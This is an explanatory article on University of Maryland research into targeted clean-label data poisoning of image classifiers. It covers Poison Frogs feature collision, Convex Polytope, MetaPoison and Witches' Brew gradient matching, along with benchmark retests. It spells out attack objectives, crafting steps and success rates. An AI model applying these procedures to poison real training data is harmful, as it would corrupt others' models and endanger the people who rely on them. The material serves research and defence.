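# University of Maryland research on data poisoning: Poison Frogs, Witches' Brew and the defenses that followed

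## What clean-label data poisoning is

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker alters some of a machine learning model's training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The attack is *clean-label* when every altered example still looks correctly labeled to a person. For example, an altered photograph of a dog still looks like the same dog and is labeled "dog", but a model trained on enough such photographs may classify one particular unaltered picture of an otter as a dog.

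Between 2018 and 2022, researchers at the University of Maryland and their collaborators showed that such attacks work against neural networks that classify images. Their two best-known methods differ in what the altered images imitate. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) altered images so that the network's internal description of them matched its description of the chosen picture. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) altered images so that their effect on training matched the chosen picture's.

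Geiping and colleagues illustrate the threat with a security system that classifies images of luggage. An attacker wants the system to pass one particular bag as safe and can alter only a small part of the training images. A human inspector checks the whole training set, and the altered images receive their correct labels. The operator trains the system, finds normal accuracy on a separate set of images, and deploys it. The system works well until the attacker's bag arrives, which it passes as safe. This scenario is hypothetical, and the experiments use public collections of photographs, but it is useful for defining terms. The image of the attacker's bag is the *target*. An ordinary training image that the attacker starts from is a *base image*, and its altered version is a *poison*. Both the operator who trains on the poisons and the resulting model are called the *victim*.

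### How an image classifier learns

To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers from 0 to 255, one for the strength of each color at each pixel. A neural network passes these numbers through a series of layers, each of which combines its inputs using adjustable weights and sends the results to the next. The last layer produces a score for each class, such as "safe" and "dangerous", and converts the scores into probabilities. The weights of all the layers make up the model's parameters, written θ.

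The numbers that reach the last layer are the image's *features*, and the space of all their possible values is *feature space*. Inception v3, a network used in several of these experiments, reduces each image to 2,048 features. The last layer separates two classes with a flat boundary in that space, so two images with nearly identical features almost always get the same label, even if they look very different to a person.

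Training sets the parameters. A *loss* function measures how badly the network's probabilities fit the correct labels, and the *gradient* of the loss with respect to θ gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent takes a small step the other way:

> θ ← θ − α ∇L(θ)

Here α is the step size. In practice each step uses a small random batch of images, and one pass through the whole dataset is an *epoch*. Training images affect the finished model only through the gradients they contribute, so an attacker who changes an image's pixels changes its gradient and, through it, the model's parameters.

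How the victim trains matters a great deal to the attacker. In *training from scratch*, all layers start from random values. In *transfer learning*, the victim adapts a network that someone else has trained on a large dataset, either by training only the last layer or by briefly retraining every layer. An operator with a few thousand luggage scans would probably choose transfer learning, because a small dataset seldom supports training from scratch. If the earlier layers come from a public model and stay frozen, the attacker can compute every image's features exactly in advance. The attacker can't do this when the victim trains from scratch, because the features change as the network learns.

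### Four attacks on the same scanner

Attacks on a classifier differ in what the attacker can change and when.

| Attack | Change to training data | Change to the input at test time | Effect on the luggage scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | None | The attacker alters the image of the bag | The altered image passes as safe |
| Indiscriminate poisoning | The attacker corrupts images or labels | None | The scanner makes errors on bags of all kinds |
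| Backdoor attack | The attacker ties a chosen pattern, the trigger, to the label "safe" | The attacker adds the trigger to a bag | Any bag with the trigger passes as safe |
| Targeted clean-label poisoning | The attacker slightly alters images that keep their correct labels | None | One chosen bag, unaltered, passes as safe |

Evasion requires the attacker to control the input when it is classified, which may not be possible. Shafahi and colleagues give the example of face recognition at a staffed security desk, where a guard can stop a visitor from wearing anything that would confuse the system. A backdoor attack has the same limitation, because somebody must put the trigger on the bag, but the attacker doesn't have to decide in advance which bag to send.

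Indiscriminate poisoning needs no access at test time. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls it availability poisoning in its current taxonomy of attacks, but says that routinely monitoring a model's accuracy usually reveals it. Targeted poisoning leaves that accuracy almost intact, and NIST describes it as "notoriously challenging to defend against".

The attacker's knowledge also varies. Shafahi and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the victim's pretrained network and its parameters but not the training data. Geiping and colleagues mostly assume the attacker knows the network's design but not its random starting values or the order in which the images will be used in training. In a *black-box* test, the attacker does not know the victim's model at all.

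### Why correct labels matter

An attacker who controlled the labels could simply add the image of the bag to the training set, marked "safe", and let the network memorize it. The clean-label condition rules this out because people label or check the data in many datasets.

ImageNet, the standard large collection of labeled photographs, is an example of such checking. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how its builders queried image search engines for each category, then paid online workers to confirm that each picture contained the object. Several workers voted on each image, and the builders asked for more votes in categories that people found hard to tell apart. An independent check of sampled categories found that 99.7% of the labels were right. A procedure like this removes mislabeled pictures very well, but it offers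 little protection against a clean-label poison, because a poisoned picture labeled "Labrador" does show a Labrador, which is all the workers are asked to confirm.

To keep the poisons inconspicuous, most experiments limit how much any pixel value can change on the 0-to-255 scale. This limit is called the *perturbation bound*, written ε. Geiping and colleagues use bounds of 8 and 16 in most of their tests. The bound is a convenient but imperfect substitute for human judgment, since people notice some small changes more easily than others.

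Checking the finished model does not help much either. The victim measures accuracy on held-out images, which do not include the attacker's bag. Even if they did, one extra error in a test set of 10,000 images would lower accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

The attacker must still get the poisons into the dataset. Shafahi and colleagues point out that an attacker can post the images online and wait for a program that collects training data to pick them up. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) adds two other routes, malicious insiders and services that accept pictures from their users. Scraped datasets are often too large to vet. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) cites one with about 9 million samples and another with about 233 million. It also cites a survey of 28 organizations, which feared data poisoning significantly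 more than other attacks on machine learning. The survey does not show that such attacks have happened in the field, but by 2025 NIST could cite research showing that an attacker with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets used for training.

### The datasets and what a budget means

The Maryland experiments rely mainly on two datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10, described in Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, including airplanes, birds, dogs and frogs. The images are only 32 by 32 pixels, so researchers can retrain a network on them hundreds of times. The version of ImageNet that the attacks use has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes.

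The attacker's *budget* is the share or number of training images that the attacker may alter. Counts give a better sense of the work involved than percentages, which make budgets sound small. 1% of CIFAR-10 is 500 images, and 0.1% of ImageNet is about 1,280.

A poisoning budget that is small relative to the whole dataset can still require access to much of one class, because Geiping and colleagues take all their poisons from the class whose label they want the target to receive. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so a 1% budget covers a tenth of that class. An ImageNet class has between 732 and 1,300 training images, so a 0.1% budget covers roughly the entire class. In the luggage scanner example, the first attacker would alter one "safe" image in ten, while the second would alter nearly every image of one type of bag.

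Schwarzschild and colleagues also object to stating poisoning budgets as percentages, because an attack's success could still change strongly when they held the poisoned share fixed and changed the size of the dataset. Two attacks with the same percentage budget on different datasets are therefore not directly comparable.

### Poisoning as a problem within a problem

The attacker looks for small changes to the training images that will cause a model trained on them in the ordinary way to give the target the attacker's chosen label. This is hard because the attacker picks only the changes, and the victim's training then determines the model's parameters. Mathematicians call this a *bilevel* problem because one optimization contains another.

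Let xᵢ be the training images and yᵢ their correct labels, for i from 1 to N. Let Δᵢ be the change to image i, xₜ the target, and y′ the label that the attacker wants for it. F(x, θ) is the network's output for image x, and L is the loss. In the form that Geiping and colleagues use, with a single target, the problem is:

> Attacker: choose Δ to minimize L( F(xₜ, θ(Δ)), y′ )
>
> Victim: θ(Δ) is the θ that minimizes (1/N) Σᵢ L( F(xᵢ + Δᵢ, θ), yᵢ )

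Δ may not change any pixel by more than ε, and Δᵢ must be zero for every image outside the budget. The target appears only in the attacker's line because the victim never trains on it. The victim's line contains only correct labels, which is the clean-label condition.

This problem is manageable for simple models. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, describes early attacks on support vector machines and similar classifiers, where the attacker can solve the victim's training problem exactly. A deep network has no such solution. Its parameters come from a long chain of gradient steps, each of which depends on the one before. To learn how one pixel affects the final label of the bag, the attacker would have to differentiate through the entire chain and repeat the calculation after every adjustment to the poisons.

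The chain of training steps is long even for small images. Huang and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 victims for 200 epochs in batches of 125 images, which comes to 80,000 steps. Storing and reversing that many steps would take an impractical amount of memory and computation, and numerical errors accumulate along the way. Even poisons computed exactly for one training run may fail in the next, because the victim's starting values and the order of the images are random and unknown to the attacker. When Huang and colleagues made poisons with a single network, the poisons suited that network at that stage of training and did not steer newly initialized ones.

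Practical attacks therefore replace the full problem with one that takes less computation. Huang and colleagues look only two training steps ahead and average over 24 networks at different stages of training. Poison Frogs and Witches' Brew do not simulate any of the victim's training steps.

### The Maryland group and its predecessor

Tom Goldstein, a computer scientist at Maryland, co-wrote both attack papers. His Maryland colleague Tudor Dumitras and Christoph Studer of Cornell University worked with him on Poison Frogs. The Maryland group worked on Witches' Brew with Jonas Geiping and Michael Moeller of the University of Siegen in Germany and Gavin Taylor of the US Naval Academy. John Dickerson and Soheil Feizi, also at Maryland, worked with Goldstein on an early defense.

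Much of the money came from the US military, including the Office of Naval Research and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Herd (2020) reported in *$3.1M Award Aims to Prevent Attacks on AI Security Measures* that DARPA had awarded $3.1 million to a team led by Goldstein. The award was part of a program called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), which began in 2019. According to DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception*, existing defenses tended to work only against particular attacks, and the program sought defenses that would work against broad categories of attack.

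The group did not invent clean-label poisoning of neural networks. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, had already demonstrated it at Stanford, as a by-product of work on explaining predictions. An influence function estimates how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more, without retraining the model. For an example z, the estimated shift in the parameters is

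> −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Roughly, H measures how firmly the rest of the data holds the parameters in place. By extending the calculation to the pixels of z, Koh and Liang could find the changes to a training image that would most increase the loss on a chosen test image. They adjusted the image in that direction, retrained the model, and repeated the cycle up to 100 times. The changes were too small for a person to see.

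Koh and Liang attacked an Inception v3 network that distinguished dogs from fish. It had 1,800 training images and correctly classified 591 of 600 test images. They targeted each of those 591 images separately. Altering one training image flipped the prediction for 335 of them, an *attack success rate* (the share of trials in which the target receives the attacker's label) of 57%. Altering two raised the rate to 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one.

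The setting favored the attacker, since Koh and Liang froze every layer except the last. They expected the attack to become harder as the training set grew. They also noticed that the poisoned images looked nearly unchanged but had moved far in feature space, which they thought might help detect the attack. A year later, Shafahi and colleagues based their method on that movement, beginning with the same dog and fish images.

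## Poison Frogs (2018): poisoning by matching features

In *Poison Frogs*, Shafahi and colleagues start from a base image in the class the attacker wants the target to receive, and alter it until the network computes nearly the same features for both images, which is called a *feature collision*. In the luggage example, the attacker alters a scan of a harmless bag so that its features match those of the attacker's own bag, although it still looks like the harmless one. A labeler correctly marks it "safe". A model that learns this label will probably pass the attacker's bag too, because its last layer receives almost the same numbers for both.

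A few weeks earlier, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), a Maryland team with some of the same members, had presented a closely related attack called StingRay in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*. It also uses correctly labeled poisons to change the label a model gives one chosen example. Shafahi and colleagues considered StingRay less realistic because its poisons had to fill at least an eighth of every training batch.

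### The objective and the two-step update

The poison p is the image x that solves

> p = argmin ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here f(x) is the list of features that the network computes for x, t is the target, and b is the base image. The first term sums the squared differences between the poison's features and the target's, and the second does the same for the pixels of the poison and the base image. A larger β makes the poison look more like the base image, but its features then match the target's less closely.

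The attacker starts with x = b and repeats two steps:

> Forward: x̂ = x − λ∇‖f(x) − f(t)‖²
>
> Backward: x ← (x̂ + λβb) / (1 + λβ)

With the network's parameters fixed, the forward step changes the pixels in the direction that brings the image's features closer to the target's, using step size λ. The backward step then takes a weighted average of the result and the base image.

Suppose a pixel has the value 100 in the base image and the forward step raises it to 110. If λβ is 0.25, the backward step gives (110 + 0.25 × 100) / 1.25 = 108, which is a fifth of the way back. If every forward step kept adding 10, the pixel would settle at 140, where the backward step cancels the forward step. The penalty therefore reduces large changes but sets no fixed limit on them. Shafahi and colleagues also tried a version with a fixed limit, which drops the second term and resets any pixel that differs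 from its base value by more than ε.

### One poison against a frozen network

The main experiment used Koh and Liang's task of telling dogs from fish, with the same Inception v3 network and every layer frozen except the last. The training set held 900 images of each class. Shafahi and colleagues targeted each of 1,099 test images in turn. For each one, they made one poison from an image of the other class, added it to the training set, and trained the last layer from random starting values.

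All 1,099 attacks succeeded, whereas Koh and Liang's attack had succeeded 57% of the time with one altered image. The poisoned models gave the wrong label a median probability of 99.6%. Accuracy on the test images fell from 99.5% by an average of 0.2 percentage points, and never by more than 0.4.

In the published NeurIPS 2018 reviews, one reviewer called the paper's comparison with Koh and Liang misleading because Koh and Liang limited the change to each pixel, whereas the objective above only penalizes the total change. The published paper also reports results with a firm limit of ε = 2, and the success rate was again 100%.

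Shafahi and colleagues attribute the perfect score to there being more trainable weights in the last layer (2,048) than training examples (1,801, including the poison). With more unknowns than equations, training can find weights that fit every example, as long as no two images are identical. The model therefore learns the poison's label and gives the same label to the target, which lies at almost the same point in feature space. If there were many more examples than weights, training might leave the poison misclassified and the target unharmed, so Shafahi and colleagues warn that 100% success is not generally possible in transfer learning. All 100 attacks still succeeded when they added a third class, cats, which brought 900 more images but also another 2,048 weights.

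Poison Frogs also found that adding one poison rotated the model's boundary between dogs and fish by 23 degrees on average, enough to put the poison and the target on the same side. Most of the rotation happened in the first epoch, so the attack probably doesn't depend on the victim training for long.

An attacker can easily plant a single image in a training set. The University of Maryland's web page *Poison Frogs! Targeted Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) describes a company that asks employees for photographs to train its face recognition system. An employee could submit a poisoned photograph and later control how the system identifies a chosen face.

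### When every layer can change

The attack became much harder when the victim retrained the whole network. Shafahi and colleagues tested this on a small version of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, which classified 74.5% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. They started from its trained parameters and retrained all layers for ten epochs on CIFAR-10 plus the poisons.

An attack using one poisoned frog image to target an airplane image failed when retraining could change the network's earlier layers. Before retraining, the poison's features overlapped with the airplane's, as intended. Afterward, the poison's features were back among those of other frogs, and the target's were still among those of other airplanes. The poison had exploited a flaw in the earlier layers that turned small pixel changes into a large movement in feature space. Training on the poison with the label "frog"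 corrected that flaw.

The remedy was to make the poisons harder to separate from the target. Before matching features, the attacker blends a faint copy of the target into each base image:

> b ← 0.3t + 0.7b

This *watermark*, an overlay at 30% opacity, gives the poison some of the target's content. The attacker also makes about 50 poisons from different base images, so that the network cannot separate them all from the target with one small correction. In tests on one airplane image, the attack failed when Shafahi and colleagues left out the overlay, the variety of base images, or the feature matching.

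A successful attack on a network with frozen earlier layers moves the decision boundary past the target. When the whole network is retrained, the boundary rotates by only a fraction of a degree, and the earlier layers instead change so that the target's features move with the poisons' features into the base class.

With 50 poisons, about 60% of attacks made the network classify a bird as a dog. A fainter overlay of 20% worked less well. Attacks that made it classify an airplane as a frog succeeded 53% of the time for randomly chosen airplanes and 70% of the time for the 50 airplanes it had classified correctly but with the least confidence. These outliers lie far from most other airplanes, so the network can change their label without changing how it classifies many training images.

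The overlay makes the clean-label condition harder to meet. If a pixel is 100 in the base image and 200 in the target, blending alone moves it to 130 before the feature matching begins. Shafahi and colleagues admit that some frogs in the airplane attacks did not look clean, but argue that a labeler who had never seen the target might not recognize it.

A NeurIPS reviewer also doubted the contrast between frozen and fully retrained networks, because the two experiments used different networks and datasets. Another reviewer asked for black-box tests, since the attacker in every experiment had access to the victim's exact network. The Maryland group produced evidence on both points with its next attack.

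### Convex Polytope: surrounding the target

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, tried to poison networks that the attacker has never seen. Feature collision works poorly for this because each network computes its own features, so a poison that matches the target in one network may be far from it in another. The attacker can try to match features on several substitute networks at once, but this puts thousands of constraints on each image, and the optimization tends to meet them by adding visible parts of the target to the poison. In one example, a fish tail appeared in a picture of a hook.

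Their method, *Convex Polytope*, does not require any single poison to match the target. It places several poisons around the target in feature space. For k poisons p₁ to pₖ and one network, the attacker solves

> minimize ‖f(t) − Σⱼ cⱼ f(pⱼ)‖², with every cⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ cⱼ = 1

while keeping every pixel change within ε. When the expression reaches zero, the target's features are a weighted average of the poisons' features. The target then lies inside the shape that has the poisons as its corners, which is the convex polytope of the name. With several substitute networks, the attacker adds up the corresponding terms, scaled to be comparable, and lets the weights cⱼ differ from one network to another.

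Zhu and colleagues prove that if the target lies inside this shape, any linear classifier that gives all the poisons one label must give the target the same label. For example, suppose there is only one feature, with the poisons at 2 and 10 and the target at 6. No threshold can put both poisons on one side and the target on the other. Feature collision would need a poison very close to 6, but here each poison is 4 away. Because the poisons don't have to be so close to the target, the attack should carry over better to an unknown network, where all the positions shift somewhat.

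In their main test, Zhu and colleagues altered 5 ship images in a set of 500, with ε = 25.5, to make the victim network classify a frog as a ship. They crafted the poisons using 18 substitute networks and tested them on victims of eight designs, two of which were not among the substitutes. Only the victim's last layer was trainable. Convex Polytope's success rate was near or above 50% on most designs, while feature collision's never exceeded 50%.

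The basic form of Convex Polytope almost never worked when victims retrained every layer. Because this comparison uses one dataset and a similar set of networks, it supports the 2018 claim that full retraining is harder to attack. Surrounding the target at several layers raised success above 60% against network designs that the attacker had used as substitutes, but GoogLeNet, whose design differed more, remained difficult to attack.

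Convex Polytope is also slow. Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, report that it took about 17 hours on a graphics processor to make five poisons. They also found that the optimization does not push the target further in once it is barely inside the shape, so a slight shift in the features on another network can leave the target outside. Their own attack sets every weight cⱼ to 1/k, which puts the target near the center. It was about 12 times as fast as Convex Polytope and succeeded more often.

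### The group's own retest

By 2020 researchers had tested these attacks on different networks, datasets and pairs of classes, often with few trials. Shafahi and colleagues, for example, ran 30 trials for each number of poisons in their bird and dog tests. Schwarzschild and colleagues, a Maryland team that included Goldstein, re-created the original experiments, then changed them one condition at a time. They ran 100 trials per condition, each with one of ten pretrained networks and a randomly chosen target, base class and set of base images.

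The retest of feature collision started with the fully retrained AlexNet, using 50 poisons, the 30% overlay and no pixel limit. The attack succeeded 92% of the time, well above the 2018 figures. The retest used 20 training epochs instead of ten, at a similar learning rate, but the reason for the higher success rate is not clear.

| Condition | Success of feature collision |
|---|---|
| Original setting, random classes | 92% |
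| Only airplanes as targets and frogs as base images | 80% |
| Normalized data, random flips and crops, a different optimizer | 51% |
| ResNet-18 pretrained on a separate dataset | 16% |
| Target mirrored left to right | 7% |
| Pixel changes limited to ε = 8 | 7% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4% |
| Poisons made on AlexNet, victim a ResNet-18 | 4% |

The 51% figure combines several ordinary training practices. The victim used data augmentation, flipping and cropping images so that the network saw slightly different versions of each one in each epoch. The victim also used stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead of Adam, another common variant of gradient descent. When Schwarzschild and colleagues kept Adam and added the other changes, feature collision succeeded even less often, at 42%. Their statement that models trained with SGD are harder to poison therefore does not hold for this attack.

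The mirrored target matters for attacks on physical objects. The attacker prepares the poisons for one image of the bag, but the scanner will record the bag from another angle. Mirroring only roughly approximates this change, yet it defeated most of the attacks.

The result at ε = 8 shows how much the original method relied on large changes to the images. Schwarzschild and colleagues print two images that would not be convincing clean-label poisons: a cat that feature collision distorted beyond recognition, and a very noisy airplane made by Convex Polytope at its original limit of 25.5.

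They then built a standard benchmark that used ε = 8, shared pretrained networks, and the same randomly assigned targets and base images for every attack. In its transfer-learning test, the victim freezes a network pretrained on CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes, and trains a new last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of them poisons. Feature collision succeeded in 22% of *white-box* trials, where the attacker had the victim's network, and in 7% of black-box trials, averaged over two networks unfamiliar to the attacker. When the victim trained from scratch on all of CIFAR-10, with 500 poisons, the attack succeeded in 0%, 1% and 3% of trials on three networks, an average of 1.33%.

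These are the figures in the paper's main text and on the online leaderboard that Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues maintain. The paper's appendix gives 16% and 3.5% for the white-box and black-box transfer tests, so the exact values are uncertain, but both sets of figures are far below 92%.

Convex Polytope did somewhat better than feature collision in the white-box test, at 33%, but no better in the black-box test, the setting Zhu and colleagues had designed it for. The number of poisons made a larger difference. With 250 poisons instead of 25, feature collision reached 93% in the white-box test and 17% in the black-box test. When the attacker also made the poisons on several networks at once, feature collision's black-box success rose to 69%, compared with 37% for Convex Polytope. But the training set has only 250 images per class, so an attacker using 250 poisons alters every image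 of the base class.

Schwarzschild and colleagues considered even 25 of the 250 a large budget. They searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and counted how many of the first 100 results came from each source. The most common source supplied 5 to 14 of them, depending on the class.

The two attacks also show why the team objects to setting poison budgets as a percentage of the training data. With 1% of the data poisoned in the original settings, feature collision's success rate rose from 46% to 78% as the training set grew from 500 images to 50,000, while Convex Polytope's fell from 100% to 26%.

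### What survives of the 2018 claim

The one-poison experiment and the benchmark's white-box transfer test both use a frozen network that the attacker knows, but success fell from 100% in the first to 22% in the second. The benchmark's poisons probably did not come close enough to the target. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 pixel values to adjust, far fewer than the photographs in the dog and fish test, where a limit of 2 per pixel was enough. Shafahi and colleagues had already noticed that base images with higher resolution needed fewer steps. The ratio of weights to examples does not explain the drop, because the benchmark's ResNet-18 has 5,120 weights (512 features for each of ten classes) for 2,500 examples, and clean models trained this way fit 99.98% of their training images.

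A recent outside test fits this explanation. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, followed the benchmark's procedure with 500 poisons and a known network. Feature collision succeeded in 15% of trials at ε = 8, 25% at ε = 16 and 35% at ε = 22. Each rate comes from 20 trials, so the trend is only suggestive. Bullseye Polytope succeeded in at least 95% of trials at every limit.

The finding about outliers has held up well, and it means that all of these averages hide large differences between targets. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ranked CIFAR-10 test images by how reliably clean models classified them throughout training, and kept only targets that every clean model classified correctly by the end. In transfer learning, feature collision succeeded against 1.2% of the most reliably classified targets and 28.4% of the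 least reliable ones. An attacker who can choose among several targets therefore has a much better chance than one who needs a particular target to be misclassified.

"Poison Frogs" showed that correctly labeled images can still poison a model built on a known, frozen network, and that one altered image can be enough when the images are large and the training set is small. Its stronger results with full retraining depended on visible changes and a favorable setup. Shafahi and colleagues did not test feature collision against unknown networks, where it is weak, or against training from scratch, where it is almost useless. Bullseye Polytope shows that attacks on features can be much stronger when the network is known, with 85% success in the benchmark's white-box transfer test. On CIFAR-10 models trained from scratch, however, it succeeded only 2.33% of the time, compared with 26% for gradient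 matching, which does not rely on fixed features.

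## Witches' Brew (2020): poisoning by matching gradients

Feature collision almost never works when the victim trains from scratch, because the network's features keep changing after the attacker has made the poisons. MetaPoison, which Huang and colleagues published a few months before Witches' Brew, was the first targeted clean-label attack to succeed in this setting. It worked on CIFAR-10 but required too much computation for ImageNet.

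### MetaPoison and its cost

MetaPoison simulates small parts of the victim's training. Huang and colleagues keep 24 networks at different stages of training, copy each one, and train the copy for two steps on data that includes the poisons. They measure how far each copy is from giving the target the attacker's label, average the results, and adjust the poisons' pixels to reduce that average. Between adjustments, every network trains for one more epoch on clean data, and any network that has finished training restarts from new random values. After 60 rounds, the poisons should work at any stage of training and from any starting point.

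In the main test, the attacker altered dog pictures making up 1% of CIFAR-10 so that the victim network would classify a chosen bird as a dog. Huang and colleagues used 10 target birds and trained 6 victims from scratch for each. The attack succeeded 72% of the time on ResNet20, a small modern network, and between 40% and 90% across all the networks and class pairs they tried. Feature collision never succeeded on the same dog and bird task.

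Huang and colleagues reported that making 500 poisons takes about six hours on one graphics processor (GPU). Geiping and colleagues calculated that the procedure takes as much computation as nearly 8,900 epochs of ordinary training. They estimated that poisoning a ResNet-18 this way on ImageNet would take more than 500 GPU days.

### Imitating the gradient of a mislabeled image

If the attacker could add the target to the training set with the wrong label, the victim's training would directly reduce

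> L_adv(θ) = L( F(xₜ, θ), y′ )

which is the loss on the target xₜ when the "correct" answer is the attacker's label y′. Geiping and colleagues call this the *adversarial loss*. The clean-label condition rules out the mislabeled image, but correctly labeled images can have the same effect if their gradients add up to the gradient of the adversarial loss.

An exact match is impractical because gradients vary enormously in size over the course of training. Geiping and colleagues match only the direction, which they measure by *cosine similarity*. This is 1 for two gradients that point the same way, 0 for gradients at right angles, and −1 for opposite ones. The attacker minimizes

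> B(Δ, θ) = 1 − (g · h) / (‖g‖ ‖h‖)

where g is the gradient of the adversarial loss and h is the sum of the poisons' own training gradients, computed with their correct labels.

Suppose a network has only two parameters, with g = (3, 4) and h = (4, 3). The product g · h is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, and both gradients have length 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96 and the loss B is 0.04. If the victim takes a small step of size α to reduce the loss on the poisons, the adversarial loss falls by about 24α. The same step on the mislabeled target itself would lower it by about 25α, so the poisons are nearly as effective even though they are all correctly labeled.

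To make the poisons, the attacker takes a network already trained on clean data and keeps its parameters fixed. The attacker picks training images from the class they want the network to assign to the target, adds random changes within the bound ε, and adjusts the pixels over 250 steps to reduce B, clipping any change that exceeds ε after each step. The attacker repeats this from eight random starts and keeps the set of poisons with the lowest B. Each step uses only the poisons and the target, so the attacker neither needs the rest of the training set nor simulates the victim's training.

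The poisons must also work when the victim augments its training data. The basic method always succeeded against ResNet-18 victims trained without augmentation, but only 32.5% of the time against those trained with it. Geiping and colleagues raised that rate to 91.25% by applying random flips and crops to the poisons while optimizing them.

### Why the poisons work on a network they were not made for

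Geiping and colleagues' Proposition 1 sets out conditions under which ordinary training on the poisoned data reduces the adversarial loss. The victim must train by gradient descent, and the adversarial loss must be smooth and unable to fall forever. If the training gradient points at least partly in the direction of the adversarial gradient, a small enough training step then lowers the adversarial loss. According to the proof, a step of size α is small enough if

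> α C < cos γ · ‖∇L_adv‖ / ‖∇L‖

where γ is the angle between the two gradients, L is the training loss on the whole dataset, and C limits how quickly the adversarial gradient can change. (The proposition itself prints the ratio on the right upside down.) If the similarity also stays above some fixed positive value from some point in training onward, the adversarial gradient shrinks to zero.

This result does not guarantee that the attack succeeds. A gradient of zero means that the adversarial loss has stopped changing, possibly at a value too high to change the target's label. The proposition also assumes plain gradient descent on the full dataset, while real victims use small random batches and momentum.

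The hardest condition to meet is that the alignment must last throughout training. The attacker optimizes the poisons for one set of parameters, those of a fully trained clean network, but the victim's network starts from random values and passes through thousands of other sets. Geiping and colleagues give one reason to expect the alignment to carry over. If the pixel changes were unlimited, the best poison would be a copy of the target, and its gradient would match at every set of parameters. A poison with limited changes might keep some of this property.

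Witches' Brew tested this explanation by training one clean and one poisoned ResNet-18 and measuring the similarity between the training gradient and the adversarial gradient in every epoch. The similarity started positive for both networks but later turned negative for the clean one, which means that further training made the attacker's label less likely for the target. It stayed positive throughout training for the poisoned network. The average similarity can be small, because with a 1% budget a batch of 128 images contains only about one poison, but small steps in a consistent direction add up. The result supports the explanation, although it covers only one pair of networks.

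### Results on CIFAR-10

Geiping and colleagues drew 10 random cases, each with its own target, pair of classes and base images, and trained 8 victim networks from scratch for each case. Every success rate in the table therefore comes from 80 networks but only 10 targets. The poisoning budget was 1% of the training images. For the two methods that match features, they kept their own procedure, including the augmentation, and replaced only the loss.

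| Method | ResNet-18, ε = 16 | Six-layer network, ε = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 90% | 86.25% |
| MetaPoison | 42.5% | 35% |
| Bullseye Polytope loss | 3.75% | 78.75% |
| Feature collision loss | 1.25% | 52.5% |

Feature-based attacks can work even when the network is trained from scratch. They did fairly well on the six-layer network but failed on the deeper ResNet-18, where the pixel limit was also tighter.

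The comparison probably understates how well MetaPoison works. Huang and colleagues had tuned it for ε = 8 combined with a slight shift in the image's colors, and the test did not allow the color shift. On the six-layer network, Geiping and colleagues ran MetaPoison with ε = 16 because it did worse at 32. But gradient matching was much faster and used only one network, while MetaPoison used 24.

The attack's success rate fell from 91.25% to 61.25% when Geiping and colleagues matched the size of the gradients as well as their direction. In a separate test, it fell to 40% when they stopped the optimization after 50 steps. The poisoned models' accuracy on other images was within about 0.1 percentage points of the clean models'.

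### Results on ImageNet and a commercial service

On ImageNet, the attack succeeded 80% of the time against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, with a budget of 0.05% and ε = 8. That budget is about 640 images, or roughly half of one class. Making the poisons took less than four GPU hours. The attacker could download a public pretrained network instead of training an ImageNet model.

Because training on ImageNet takes a lot of compute, Geiping and colleagues trained only one victim model for each of 10 targets. The 80% therefore means that the attack succeeded in 8 of 10 trials. This shows that it can work at this scale, but is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 45% to 97%.

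An attacker who posts images online can't be sure that the victim will collect all of them. To simulate this, Geiping and colleagues gave the attacker's network a random half of ImageNet and trained the victim on a different random half, which left out about half of the poisons. The attack succeeded in 4 of 5 runs. When they discarded 70% of the data instead of half, it succeeded in 3 of 5.

The researchers also tested Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains a model on a customer's images without revealing its design. They uploaded a version of ImageNet poisoned to make one picture of an otter pass for a Labrador, and had the service train five models. "Labrador retriever" was among the top five predictions for the otter in all five models but came first in only one, so by the usual definition the attack succeeded once in five runs. This test used ε = 32, four times the limit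 in the main ImageNet test. MetaPoison had earlier succeeded against the same service more than 15% of the time, over 20 models trained on CIFAR-10 with a 0.5% budget. Both results show that black-box attacks on a commercial system are possible, but not that they are reliable.

### Where gradient matching weakens

Gradient matching did worse on the Maryland group's benchmark, which sets ε = 8 and uses 100 fixed trials. With 500 poisons made on a ResNet-18, it succeeded in 45% of trials on new ResNet-18 victims but only 8% on VGG11, an older and different design. The smaller pixel limit probably explains much of the fall from 90%, but the benchmark also trains victims for 200 epochs instead of 40 and uses different targets.

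Geiping and colleagues report an average success rate of 29.67% over the benchmark's three networks, while Schwarzschild and colleagues report 26%. The whole difference comes from MobileNetV2, where Geiping's team found 36% and Schwarzschild's found 25%. Neither team explains the discrepancy. With 100 trials per network, random variation between training runs could account for at least part of it.

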